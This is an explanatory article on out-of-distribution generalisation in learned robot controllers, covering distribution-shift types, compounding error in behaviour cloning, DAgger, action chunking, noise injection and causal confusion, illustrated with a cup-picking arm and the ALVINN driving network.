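# Out-of-distribution generalisation in learned control systems and how it is measured

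## What is a learned controller, and what is out of distribution for it?

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly reads sensors and chooses actions for a physical system, such as a robot arm, a car or a drone. Its rule for choosing actions comes from data instead of an engineer's equations. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the controller's ability to keep working in conditions that its training data did not cover. Engineers cannot record every kitchen, road or gust of wind in advance, so some gap between training and use is normal. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose makers train it in a laboratory or a simulator, though the homes where it works always differ from both.

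One such robot is an arm that has to pick up a cup from a table. It repeats the same loop several times a second. The *state* (s) is everything in the scene that affects what happens next, including the arm's joint angles and the cup's position, weight and slipperiness. The arm has no direct access to most of this. It receives an *observation* (o), here a camera image and some joint readings. The controller, which roboticists also call a *policy* (π), takes the observation and outputs an *action* (a), such as "move the gripper two centimetres left". Physics then determines the next state (s′), and the loop repeats. One complete attempt to pick up the cup is a *rollout*, and the number of decision steps in it is the *horizon* (H).

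Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard notation for the rest of the setup. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and action a. A reward function scores each step, for example 1 when the cup leaves the table and 0 otherwise. The arm runs in *closed loop*, which means each action changes what the policy observes next. If a badly aimed grasp knocks the cup over, the next image shows the cup on its side. By contrast, when a program that labels photographs mislabels one, the next photograph stays the same.

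### Three uses for a recording

Suppose a person has guided the arm by remote control through a few hundred pickups while a computer recorded every observation and action. Engineers can turn this recording into a controller in three ways.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the data as pairs (s\*, a\*) of a state that the expert visited and the action that the expert took there. Training searches a class of policies for the one with the smallest average loss ℓ(π(s\*), a\*), where ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. This is ordinary supervised learning, which needs no reward and no further contact with the robot, and it can produce a very capable controller from relatively few demonstrations. However, the loss is averaged only over states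 that the expert visited.

*Offline reinforcement learning* attaches a reward to each recorded step and looks for the policy that would collect the most total reward. The recording can include poor attempts, since these receive low rewards, and the resulting policy can in principle outperform the people who made the recording. To do so, it must choose some actions they did not, and the algorithm has to estimate the value of those actions without trying them. These estimates tend to be too high.

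The remaining option is to fit a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the present state and action. A planner then uses the model to compare candidate action sequences and executes the one with the best predicted outcome. The model's predictions have to generalise, and they can become outdated. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade until the predictions of its learned dynamics model become dangerously inaccurate. The equivalent for the cup arm would be gripper pads that wear smooth.

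A policy trained by trial and error in a simulator instead generates its own data. It drops thousands of simulated cups and learns from the states its mistakes lead to. Kirk and colleagues argued in 2021 that reinforcement learning needed too many trials, and was too unsafe, to start from scratch on real machines. A large part of the training therefore had to happen offline or in simulation, and the policy still had to work reasonably well as soon as it was deployed. Real tables differ from simulated ones, so a gap between training and use remains. Engineers often respond with *domain randomisation*, varying the colours, masses and friction in the simulator in the hope that real conditions fall within the range.

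### Where a shift comes from

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution of situations from which the training data came. For the cup arm, it amounts to how often the cup in the recordings was on the left, white, full, and so on. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution of situations in use. A situation is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it has low or zero probability under the training distribution.

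Statisticians classify shifts by what happens to the relation between inputs x and correct outputs y, and Sinha and colleagues apply these terms to robots. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct output for each input does not, as when a drone trained on daytime images flies at night. In *label shift*, the frequency of the correct outputs changes, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In *concept shift*, the relation itself changes, as with the worn actuators. These terms were developed for predictors that do not act. A controller can cause a shift through its own actions, so the first question is whether the shift came from the controller or from the world.

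A cloned policy's small errors can compound over a rollout and take it outside its training data, even when everything about the cup task is exactly as it was in the recordings, down to the light. If the policy reaches a centimetre too far left, which no demonstrator ever did, the next image shows the gripper in a place that the data do not contain. Spencer and colleagues write ρ_π for the average distribution of states over a rollout of policy π. The training data come from the expert's distribution, ρ_π\*, but the policy has to perform on its own distribution, ρ_π, which depends on its mistakes. In their driving example, a human who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a cloned driver can learn to brake because it has just braked. One mistaken touch of the pedal then keeps it braking.

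Researchers disagree on what to call this. Spencer and colleagues class it as covariate shift. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "distributional shift" for changes in the mechanisms that generate the interaction, and explicitly exclude the gap in coverage between a dataset and the policy learned from it. The broader usage seems more practical, since the policy fails in both cases. Their distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Recordings of fifty more kinds of cup will do little to help a policy whose training data has no examples of correcting an overreach.

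For shifts that the world imposes, Wibowo and colleagues factor the probability of one turn of the loop into its parts:

p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The world can change in a rollout's starting state, in how a state produces an observation, in how an action produces a next state, or in the reward r.

| What changes | The cup arm's version |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The cup stands at the far edge of the table, where no demonstrator put it |
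| Observation | Someone has bumped the camera, which now points a few degrees lower |
| Dynamics | The cup is full, and the grip that held an empty one lets it slip |
| Task or reward | The owner now wants the cup upright on a shelf, not merely off the table |

Wibowo and colleagues also count one kind of change in the middle factor, p(a | s, o), which describes the policy. If engineers compress the network to fit a cheaper chip, the same learned policy may produce slightly different actions.

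The borders between components are partly a matter of convention. Kirk and colleagues put visual variation under the observation function. Wibowo and colleagues assign a repainted table to the initial state, a moving light to the dynamics, and only changes to the camera to the observation, so a claim of robustness to "observation shift" can refer to different tests in different papers. A shift also may not show in the images. In an example adapted from Wibowo and colleagues, the cup stands on the left 70% of the time in training. In use it stands on the left 30% of the time, but a fault has mirrored the camera feed, so the images still show it on the left 70% of the time. A program that compared the two sets of images would find no difference until the arm moved.

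The damage from a shift can differ greatly depending on which part of the control loop it affects. Wibowo and colleagues cite results for a policy that controls a simulated running robot, taken from Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark that disturbs different parts of the loop. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the observations cut the policy's total reward from 5,751 to 901, while noise of the same standard deviation on the actions cut it to 3,790. They point out that equal standard deviations are not necessarily equal disturbances, so the figures do not show that observation shifts are worse in general. They do show that a policy's score under one kind of shift can be a poor guide to its score under another. Researchers have also tested some kinds of shift more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 76% varied the state and 53% the observation,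 but only 36% the reward and 35% the dynamics, partly because it is easier to rearrange or repaint a simulated scene than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

### Between the examples and beyond them

A variable can shift by a little or a lot. Suppose the recordings cover cups of 100 to 400 grams on tables 70 to 90 centimetres high. The mildest test uses *new samples from the same distribution*, meaning more pickups gathered in the same way. Success shows that the policy has not merely memorised its recordings. Sinha and colleagues note that even without any shift, a policy can fail on rare inputs, because a finite dataset represents them poorly.

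*Interpolation* means test values within the range of the training values, and *extrapolation* means values outside it. If the demonstrators used only cups of 100, 200, 300 and 400 grams, a 250-gram cup requires interpolation and a 600-gram cup requires extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the two can mix when there are several variables. For example, a 250-gram cup on a table one metre high requires interpolation in weight and extrapolation in height if all the training tables were lower.

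Kirk and colleagues add an intermediate case, *combinatorial interpolation*. If every light cup in the recordings stood on a low table and every heavy cup on a high one, a heavy cup on a low table would combine a familiar weight and a familiar height in an unfamiliar way. It would lie outside the training set but inside the set's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses the set. If weight and height always rise together in training, the policy cannot learn that they vary independently, and every form of generalisation becomes harder. These distinctions assume that a factor has a scale, as weight and height do. "Between" means little for a factor without one, such as the pattern on a cup.

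"Out of distribution" therefore means little unless we specify the property and the training data in question. The cup on the metre-high table is OOD in height but not in weight, and adding twenty recordings at a high table to the training data would bring it into distribution. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), "distribution" should refer to the labels in most machine-learning tasks, but to the inputs in many reinforcement-learning tasks. If it refers to the labels, a photograph is OOD only when it shows a kind of object missing from the training set, so a familiar cup at dusk is in distribution, even though the same image can be OOD as an input. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. No controller could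 generalise to all OOD data, because, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes, it is obviously impossible to generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data.

An OOD input also need not cause a failure. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that whether an input is OOD depends on the training data and not on the policy, whereas OOD detectors rely on the assumption that a network does badly on unfamiliar data. A policy that ignores colour will pick up a green cup as well as a white one, even if its recordings show only white cups. Wibowo and colleagues report that in CARLA, a driving simulator, a policy trained with a method called SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 under the mildest change of weather and light. They read the training scores off published graphs, so this rise is better taken as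 no visible loss than as an improvement. The same policy scored 65 under a moderate change, 22 under a severe one, and 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts. Under the mildest change, a policy trained with another method, CURL, fell from about 87 to 34.

### ALVINN

The classic case of a learned controller leaving its training data, and one of the earliest, is the small neural network that Pomerleau (1988) presented in *ALVINN*. Trained on simulated images of roads, it steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University along a 400-metre path through woods at about 3.5 miles per hour, in snow, rain and sun. But Pomerleau recalled in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network became confused at sharp bends, where it had to extrapolate in curvature because its artificial training roads curved less than the real one.

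Around 1990 Pomerleau turned to behaviour cloning. A person drove the van while the network trained on the live camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, with the driver's current steering direction as the correct answer. The network was bound to stray from the middle of the road sometimes, but the person drove well and stayed there, so the data contained no examples of how to recover. Spencer and colleagues credit Pomerleau with the first observation of this kind of distribution shift in imitation learning.

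In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it computed the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The 15 images replaced 15 of the 200 in a training buffer, which kept a variety of steering directions so that the network would not forget how to steer through curves during a long straight stretch. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road it had not encountered before.

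Pomerleau could make the shifted images only because he could calculate both the view from a misplaced van and the right response to it. This method would not work for a toppled cup, because shifting pixels sideways can't produce an image of one.

The shifted training images also did not protect the network from changes in the world. On one poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned without difficulty and drove well. When the van drove back in the opposite direction, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the network's internal units and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and had been steering mostly by the ditch, which was now on the left. In the shifted training images, the ditch was still on the right.

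## Why do small errors carry a controller away from its training data?

When a cloned policy strays from the states in its recordings, as the overreaching cup arm did, it becomes more likely to make another error. The harm from this *compounding error* depends mainly on how long the task is and whether the controller can undo its mistakes.

### From one error to εH²

Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classical analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let ε be the probability per step that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. An engineer can estimate ε from demonstrations held back from training. Let each step incur a penalty between 0 and 1, and let the rollout last H steps. The analysis bounds how much the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's.

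Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, where ε applies. The chance of an error within the H steps is therefore at most εH. After that error, the policy may be in a state that the expert never visits, where ε no longer applies. At worst, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 on every remaining step, and at most H steps remain. The expected extra loss is therefore at most εH × H, or εH².

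A program that labels H unrelated photographs with the same error rate ε would make only εH mistakes on average, so the extra factor of H comes from the closed loop.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the worst case as a series. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the policy never finds its way back, it loses that step and all later ones, H−t+1 in total. The expected loss is then

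Hε + (H−1)ε(1−ε) + … + ε(1−ε)^(H−1)

A cup arm that makes ten decisions a second for 50 seconds and agrees with its demonstrator 99.9% of the time has ε = 0.001 and H = 500. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If the arm can never undo an error, the series gives an average loss of about 107 steps, more than a fifth of the rollout. If it undoes every error immediately, it loses only one step per error, for an average loss of 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 steps. The first loss is more than 200 times the second, but the policy would get the same score on held-back demonstrations in both cases.

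| Error rate ε | Horizon H | Chance of any error | Steps lost if no recovery | Steps lost if instant recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 500 | 39% | 107 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 39% | 213 | 0.5 |

If the controller cannot recover from errors, doubling the horizon at the same error rate multiplies the number of lost steps by about 3.4. The factor is less than four because the number of lost steps cannot exceed the length of the rollout.

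The quadratic growth is real for some problems, but the original proof had a gap. Ross and Bagnell constructed a task in which a policy with error rate ε loses on the order of εH² steps. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would not produce such a policy, because it would copy the expert in that task perfectly after a single demonstration. They closed the gap by showing that for any learning algorithm there is a task with |S| states in which N demonstrations leave an expected loss of at least about |S|H²/N. Some states never appear in the demonstrations, and the learner has no data on what the expert would do there or where its own actions would lead.

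### Recoverability, and asking the expert again

A mistake matters more when it is harder to repair. The *recoverability* constant μ is the largest extra cost that can result from letting the policy choose one action before the expert takes over for the rest of the rollout, compared with leaving the expert in charge throughout. If the cup arm reaches a centimetre too far, a skilled operator needs perhaps two or three steps to bring it back, so the extra cost is small. If the arm knocks the cup off the table, even the operator cannot complete the task, and cost accrues for the rest of the rollout. A task with many such unrecoverable mistakes has a μ close to H.

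*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) replaces one factor of H with this constant. Its argument compares a series of rollouts. The expert acts throughout the first, and in each later rollout the policy acts for one more step before the expert takes over, until the policy acts throughout. Each rollout therefore differs from the one before it in a single action. That action departs from the expert's with probability ε on average, and a departure adds at most μ to the loss. After H such changes, the extra loss is at most μεH. With μ = 1 this bound gives the 0.5 steps of the worked example, and with μ = H it gives εH² again.

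Behaviour cloning can be unsafe even when mistakes are repairable, because μ describes what the expert could repair, and a policy that has never seen a repair may not manage one. In addition, the ε in this bound is the error rate in the states that the policy reaches, whereas ordinary cloning only makes the error rate small in the expert's states.

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, to close this difference. It begins like behaviour cloning, by training a policy on expert demonstrations. The computer then runs the policy on the task and records the states it reaches, including those that result from its mistakes. The expert labels each state with the action they would have taken there. The computer adds the labelled states to the dataset and trains a new policy on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the engineer keeps the policy that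 scored best in validation. For the cup arm, the second round of training data would include images of the gripper a centimetre too far left, each labelled "move right".

The expert can also take the controls for a fraction of the steps in early rounds, since the first policies are poor and reach states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, which drops this help after the first round, often performs best. They proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, at least one policy loses no more than μεH plus a constant. ε is the error rate of the best available policy on all the collected states, so the guarantee is of little use if no policy in the class can fit the expert's corrections. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as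 the expert.

The procedure has practical drawbacks, because a half-trained policy must run on the machine and the expert must name the right action for a state without being in control. It also cannot help with irreversible mistakes. The H² lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues holds even for a learner that can ask the expert for the right action during its own rollouts, because the expert's answer cannot undo a mistake such as smashing a cup.

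### Can a better loss function remove the problem?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that for a large class of problems, plain cloning can avoid quadratic growth without interaction with the expert if it is trained with the *logarithmic loss*. For more than a decade, the earlier results had usually been taken to mean that such interaction was necessary. Under the logarithmic loss, the policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and training penalises it by log(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. The classical analysis instead counts how often the policy's action differs from the expert's. Engineers already use the logarithmic loss widely, for instance to train language models.

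The proof counts rollouts rather than steps. Let q be the chance that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a rollout. This chance is the same whichever of them is at the controls, because they behave identically until their first disagreement. The analysis therefore never has to carry an error rate over from the expert's states to the policy's, which is where the classical argument picked up its extra factor of H. If the total reward in a rollout lies between 0 and R, the policy loses at most R × q. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate policies, training with the logarithmic loss gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

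extra loss ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H does not appear explicitly. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to H. If the only reward is for completing the task, R = 1 and the loss need not grow with the horizon.

This is compatible with the table above. The εH² bound holds ε fixed while H grows, but longer demonstrations also contain more data, which a learner can use to reduce ε. In the last row, the horizon doubles and the error rate halves, so the chance of any error stays at 39% and the loss without recovery only doubles, from 107 steps to 213.

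The guarantee assumes that the set of candidate policies is *realisable*, meaning that it contains the expert's own policy. It also assumes that the policy shares its parameters across time, so that the same network acts at every step. If each step had a separate network, log |Π| would grow with H and the quadratic growth would return, as it does in the construction of Rajaraman and colleagues. Finally, the expert must be deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state. Foster and colleagues proved that if the expert varies its actions, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow as H², even with only two candidate policies.

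Human demonstrators probably violate the first and last of these. A person who guides the cup arm twice from the same position will not move it identically, and may be acting on things the camera image does not show. Foster and colleagues found that if no candidate policy matches the expert exactly, the result depends on how the mismatch is measured. If it is measured in the ordinary way, as the rate of disagreement per step, cloning that minimises the number of disagreements has an extra loss of R × H times the mismatch. Under a stricter measure, cloning with the logarithmic loss avoids the factor of H.

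The analysis also weakens the theoretical case for DAgger. When the policy shares parameters across steps and the set of policies it is chosen from includes the expert's, no interactive method can improve on logarithmic-loss cloning for every such set, even with μ = 1. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is complicated, but the correction for a wrong first move is simple. Cloning can need arbitrarily many demonstrations to learn the first move, while DAgger needs only a few episodes to learn the correction.

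In their experiments, the experts were trained neural networks, and the imitators had the same architecture but started from random weights. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking robot, and it shrank slightly for the Atari game Beamrider. It grew in a task that required closing long sequences of brackets in the right order, which the researchers attributed to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences. These are fair tests of the theorem, but their design guaranteed that the imitator could represent the expert, which no one can guarantee when the expert is a human operator.

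### Why continuous actions are different

All of the bounds so far depend on how often the policy chooses *exactly* the expert's action. That makes sense for button presses in a game, but a robot's action is usually a number. If the expert moves the gripper 2 centimetres and the policy moves it 2.001, they have disagreed. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple case in which a learner with n samples can reduce its average error to about 1/n but still has zero chance of matching the expert exactly. Then ε = 1, and the bound εH² is useless. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues also fails, because it requires the learned policy to match a deterministic expert exactly most of the time. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can compound.

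For continuous actions, the natural measure of error is the distance between the policy's action and the expert's. The effect of a small discrepancy then depends on how the physical system responds to it. A system is *stable* if the effect of a small push dies away exponentially. It is *open-loop stable* if this happens under a fixed sequence of controls, and *closed-loop stable* with a given policy if it happens while that policy chooses controls from its observations. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that cloning can be unsafe even when the system is both open-loop stable and closed-loop stable with the expert, because the cloned policy can destabilise a system that was stable without it.

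Their proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. In a version with round numbers, the state has two coordinates, p and q, the controller chooses u and v, and a prime marks the value at the next step:

System A: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, and q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

System B: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, and q′ = 0.2q + v

With u = v = 0, both systems settle to zero. System A does so only because an increase in p drives q down, and the lower q then pulls p back.

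Every demonstration near zero has p = 0. The expert sets u = −0.6q and v = 0, which keeps p at zero while q shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The recordings from A and B are identical. If p left zero, the expert would add −1.4p to u in A and +0.9p to u in B, but no recording includes this case.

A policy that copies the demonstrations must also apply −0.6q. This cancels the restraint that kept A stable, and the demonstrations don't show what the expert would replace it with. If the policy is smooth, its response to a small p is roughly linear, so u = −0.6q + ap for some number a. The next p is then (1.4 + a)p in system A and (−0.9 + a)p in system B. The error shrinks in A only if a lies between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if a lies between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a makes it shrink in both. The best compromise is a = −0.25, but the error still grows by 15% per step in either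 system and is about a thousand times larger after 50 steps.

In the full construction, half of the rollouts start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. The learner can only approximate this function from a finite number of demonstrations, and the remaining error causes p's initial small deviation from zero.

The theorem applies to policies that are smooth, react only to the present state and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. For any algorithm that produces such policies from demonstrations alone, some system in the family makes the error in use at least a constant times 1.05^H times the error attainable on the expert's data. Over 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The result holds however the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it covers offline reinforcement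 learning as well as cloning. It assumes that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, because a learner that knew it was in system A could rule out every a that fails there.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained a cloned policy on a simulated version of their construction, its error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settled by itself if nothing systematically disturbed it. The construction was designed as a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but the policies trained to imitate it showed no such growth in error. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of the kind that holds for discrete actions, but it does not predict exponential error for every robot.

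However, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the demonstrations are spread out enough that the expert's states cover a region around the usual path with a smooth probability density. In the example, some demonstrations would then start with p slightly off zero, and the expert's response would show which system it was.

A more complicated policy can also avoid the problem. It could use a = −1.4 on odd steps and a = 0.9 on even ones. In either system, p then reaches exactly zero within two steps, although in B the error more than doubles first. The policy could also choose between these two values of a at random at each step, or according to the size of p. Engineers are unlikely to write such policies by hand, but some popular methods have similar properties. A *diffusion policy* generates its actions by removing noise from a random sample in several steps, so its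 randomness can vary with the state. In the simulation, diffusion policies accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and less still when they executed several actions at a time. Simchowitz and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Switching between responses in this way can even prevent exponential error growth in a one-dimensional system that is unstable without control. But if an unstable system has enough dimensions, errors can grow exponentially under any policy, even one that remembers the whole rollout, and the only remedy is to change the data.

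### Committing to several actions

Many robot policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions, and execute it before taking a new observation. Researchers have usually attributed the benefit to the time this gives a slow network to compute, or to the longer planning it encourages. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains it in terms of stability. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them. Systems A and B both settle under fixed commands, so during a chunk an error in p would eventually shrink by 10% or 20% per step.

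Zhang and colleagues proved that if the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, whatever the horizon. The necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof also assumes that the chunks are those that some policy would produce while stabilising some model of the system, which need not be correct. Zhang and colleagues leave open how best to make a trained network satisfy this condition.

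A common control design makes robot arms open-loop stable. The policy outputs target positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each target and corrects small disturbances along the way. Zhang and colleagues tested action chunks with this kind of control on tool hang, a difficult simulated manipulation task. They trained policies on 100 demonstrations from a trained expert network, gave them the full state instead of camera images, and separately varied how many actions each policy predicted and how many it executed. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate drastically, while the number of predicted actions had a smaller effect. Since the policies had the full state and copied a deterministic expert, the gain cannot have come from compensating for missing information or inconsistent demonstrations.

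Action chunks performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without open-loop stability. A robot that is about to fall over needs to react at every step, which it can't do while executing a chunk of actions fixed in advance.

### Recording the expert's recoveries

For systems like the running robot, Zhang and colleagues studied *noise injection*. At each step the expert chooses an action, the computer adds a small random push before the machine executes it, and the recording stores the expert's intended action. The pushes take the machine slightly off course, so the expert's next actions include corrections. Pomerleau calculated the same kind of example for ALVINN by shifting camera images. Noise injection needs no such calculation, because the machine really is off course. In systems A and B, a single push to p would show which expert was acting.

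This method does not require the system to be stable by itself, but the system must be closed-loop stable under the expert, who must be able to recover from the pushes. The dynamics and the policies must also be smooth. Under these conditions, Zhang and colleagues proved that the error in use is at most proportional to (H/σ²) times the error on the demonstrations, where H is the horizon and σ is the size of the pushes. The bound therefore grows linearly with the horizon rather than exponentially. Random pushes in all directions are sufficient because the policy's own errors also enter the system through its actions. Pushes spread most in the directions where errors would compound fastest, so the noisy recordings cover those directions best.

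The recording has to contain the intended action, not the one the machine executed. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on the intended actions improved even with large pushes, of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, while policies trained on the executed actions failed badly. Some of the demonstrations, half in the main theorem, should also be free of noise. The pushes make the machine drift from its normal course, so a policy trained only on noisy runs can keep an error on that course that more data will not remove. In practice, the exact proportion made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

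On HalfCheetah, cloning with a single round of noisy recordings performed about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that adjusts the noise over several rounds to resemble the policy's own errors. On a simulated humanoid, simple noise was more reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that poor rollouts from early policies hurt DAgger there, and that DART suffered because it shaped its noise too aggressively. This helps people who cannot keep an expert on call, although the researchers leave open how much repeated interaction could add to noisy recordings.

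All of these experiments took place in simulation with trained networks as experts. A network responds to a push at the next step and never tires, whereas a person guiding an arm by remote control reacts late and may overcorrect. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for grasping, where the forces change abruptly as the fingers touch the cup. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be undesirable for highly dexterous tasks. The pushes also have to be small enough for the expert to recover from them, so the recordings will show how to correct a slightly crooked grip but not what to do after the cup has fallen.

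## Why can a controller that fits its data rely on the wrong cues?

A recording shows what the expert did but not why. A cue in the camera image can predict the expert's action in every recording without being a reason for it, and a policy that relies on that cue will fail when it no longer predicts what the expert would do. Researchers call this problem *causal confusion*, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

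The paper gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Policy A learns from images that include the dashboard, and policy B learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings closely, but only B drives well, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

A controller that learns the rule "brake if the brake light is on" can score very well on recordings. Suppose a minute of driving, recorded at ten images a second, contains one stop. The light is still off in the first image of the stop and still on in the first image after it, so the rule is wrong in 2 images out of 600 and agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time. On the road it never brakes, because the light cannot come on until the controller brakes. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the fault, because the light and the pedal are correlated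 there too. Revealing it would require an *intervention*, for example switching the light on and off at random and observing that the driver ignores it.

### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by training policies to imitate expert networks on five simulated tasks: MountainCar (an underpowered car on a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They compared policies that could observe the expert's previous action with policies that could not. In the Atari images, this action appeared as a small number in the corner. The network designs and demonstrations were the same, and every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The policies without the extra cue approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy with the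 cue fitted the held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

The same pattern can appear when nobody has planted a cue. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is a better fit) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
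| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 ± 1.8 | 1.3 ± 0.8 |
| Collisions | 6.5 ± 5.7 | 3.4 ± 2.6 |

The collision counts vary too much to be conclusive on their own, but the policy with less information did better on all three driving measures. Wang and colleagues had also perturbed the expert during recording so the data included examples of recovery, but these apparently did not prevent the problem.

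Statistics on the recordings could not identify the bad cue, which in MountainCar was the previous action. It shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two variables that did influence the expert shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard method instead measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. All three variables added less than 0.03 bits, because the present state follows from the previous state and action. Someone using this method would have concluded that none of them influenced the expert.

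De Haan and colleagues used experiments to find the right cues. They trained a single network with random parts of its input masked and gave it the mask as an extra input, so that it contained a policy for each of the 2^n subsets of the n input variables. They then ran the policy under different masks, recorded the total reward of each rollout, and used linear regression to estimate how much each variable raised or lowered it. They sampled masks with higher estimated rewards more often in later rollouts. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes and closed most of the performance gap within tens of rollouts.

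In a second version, an expert labels the states on which the masked policies disagree most. This version needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. It did not work on the Atari games.

Besides the recordings, both versions need either a reward or an expert who can be queried. They also need inputs in which each number describes one thing, so the Atari images first had to go through a network that compressed them to 30 or 50 numbers, and this reduced performance somewhat. De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy only on planted cues. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) later showed in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* how to choose the mask by varying the system's starting state, without rewards or expert queries. They proved that under certain assumptions the method never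 masks a variable that influences the expert, and applied it to two small control problems.

### Copying the last action

A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so engineers often give a policy the previous few images as well. These also reveal what the expert was just doing. If an expert driver waits at a red light and pulls away on green, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at only one moment of the recording, when the driver changes pedals. On the road, the policy would keep repeating its own previous action and never pull away. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*.

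One study tested whether clones, policies trained to imitate an expert, were copying their own earlier actions. For six simulated robots, it trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. Copying should make the clones' actions easier to predict than the expert's, and the clones were more predictable in all six tasks. The prediction error for the clone was about a third of the expert's on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and about a fortieth on a humanoid. Tasks with more predictable clones also tended to have lower rewards. Some HalfCheetah clones never started to move from rest.

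Wen and colleagues' remedy uses only the recordings. While the policy trains, a second network is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and the policy is penalised when the second network succeeds. Removing all information about the previous action would be harmful, because the correct next action is usually the same. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy can keep whatever the two actions have in common. This method improved performance in the simulated tasks.

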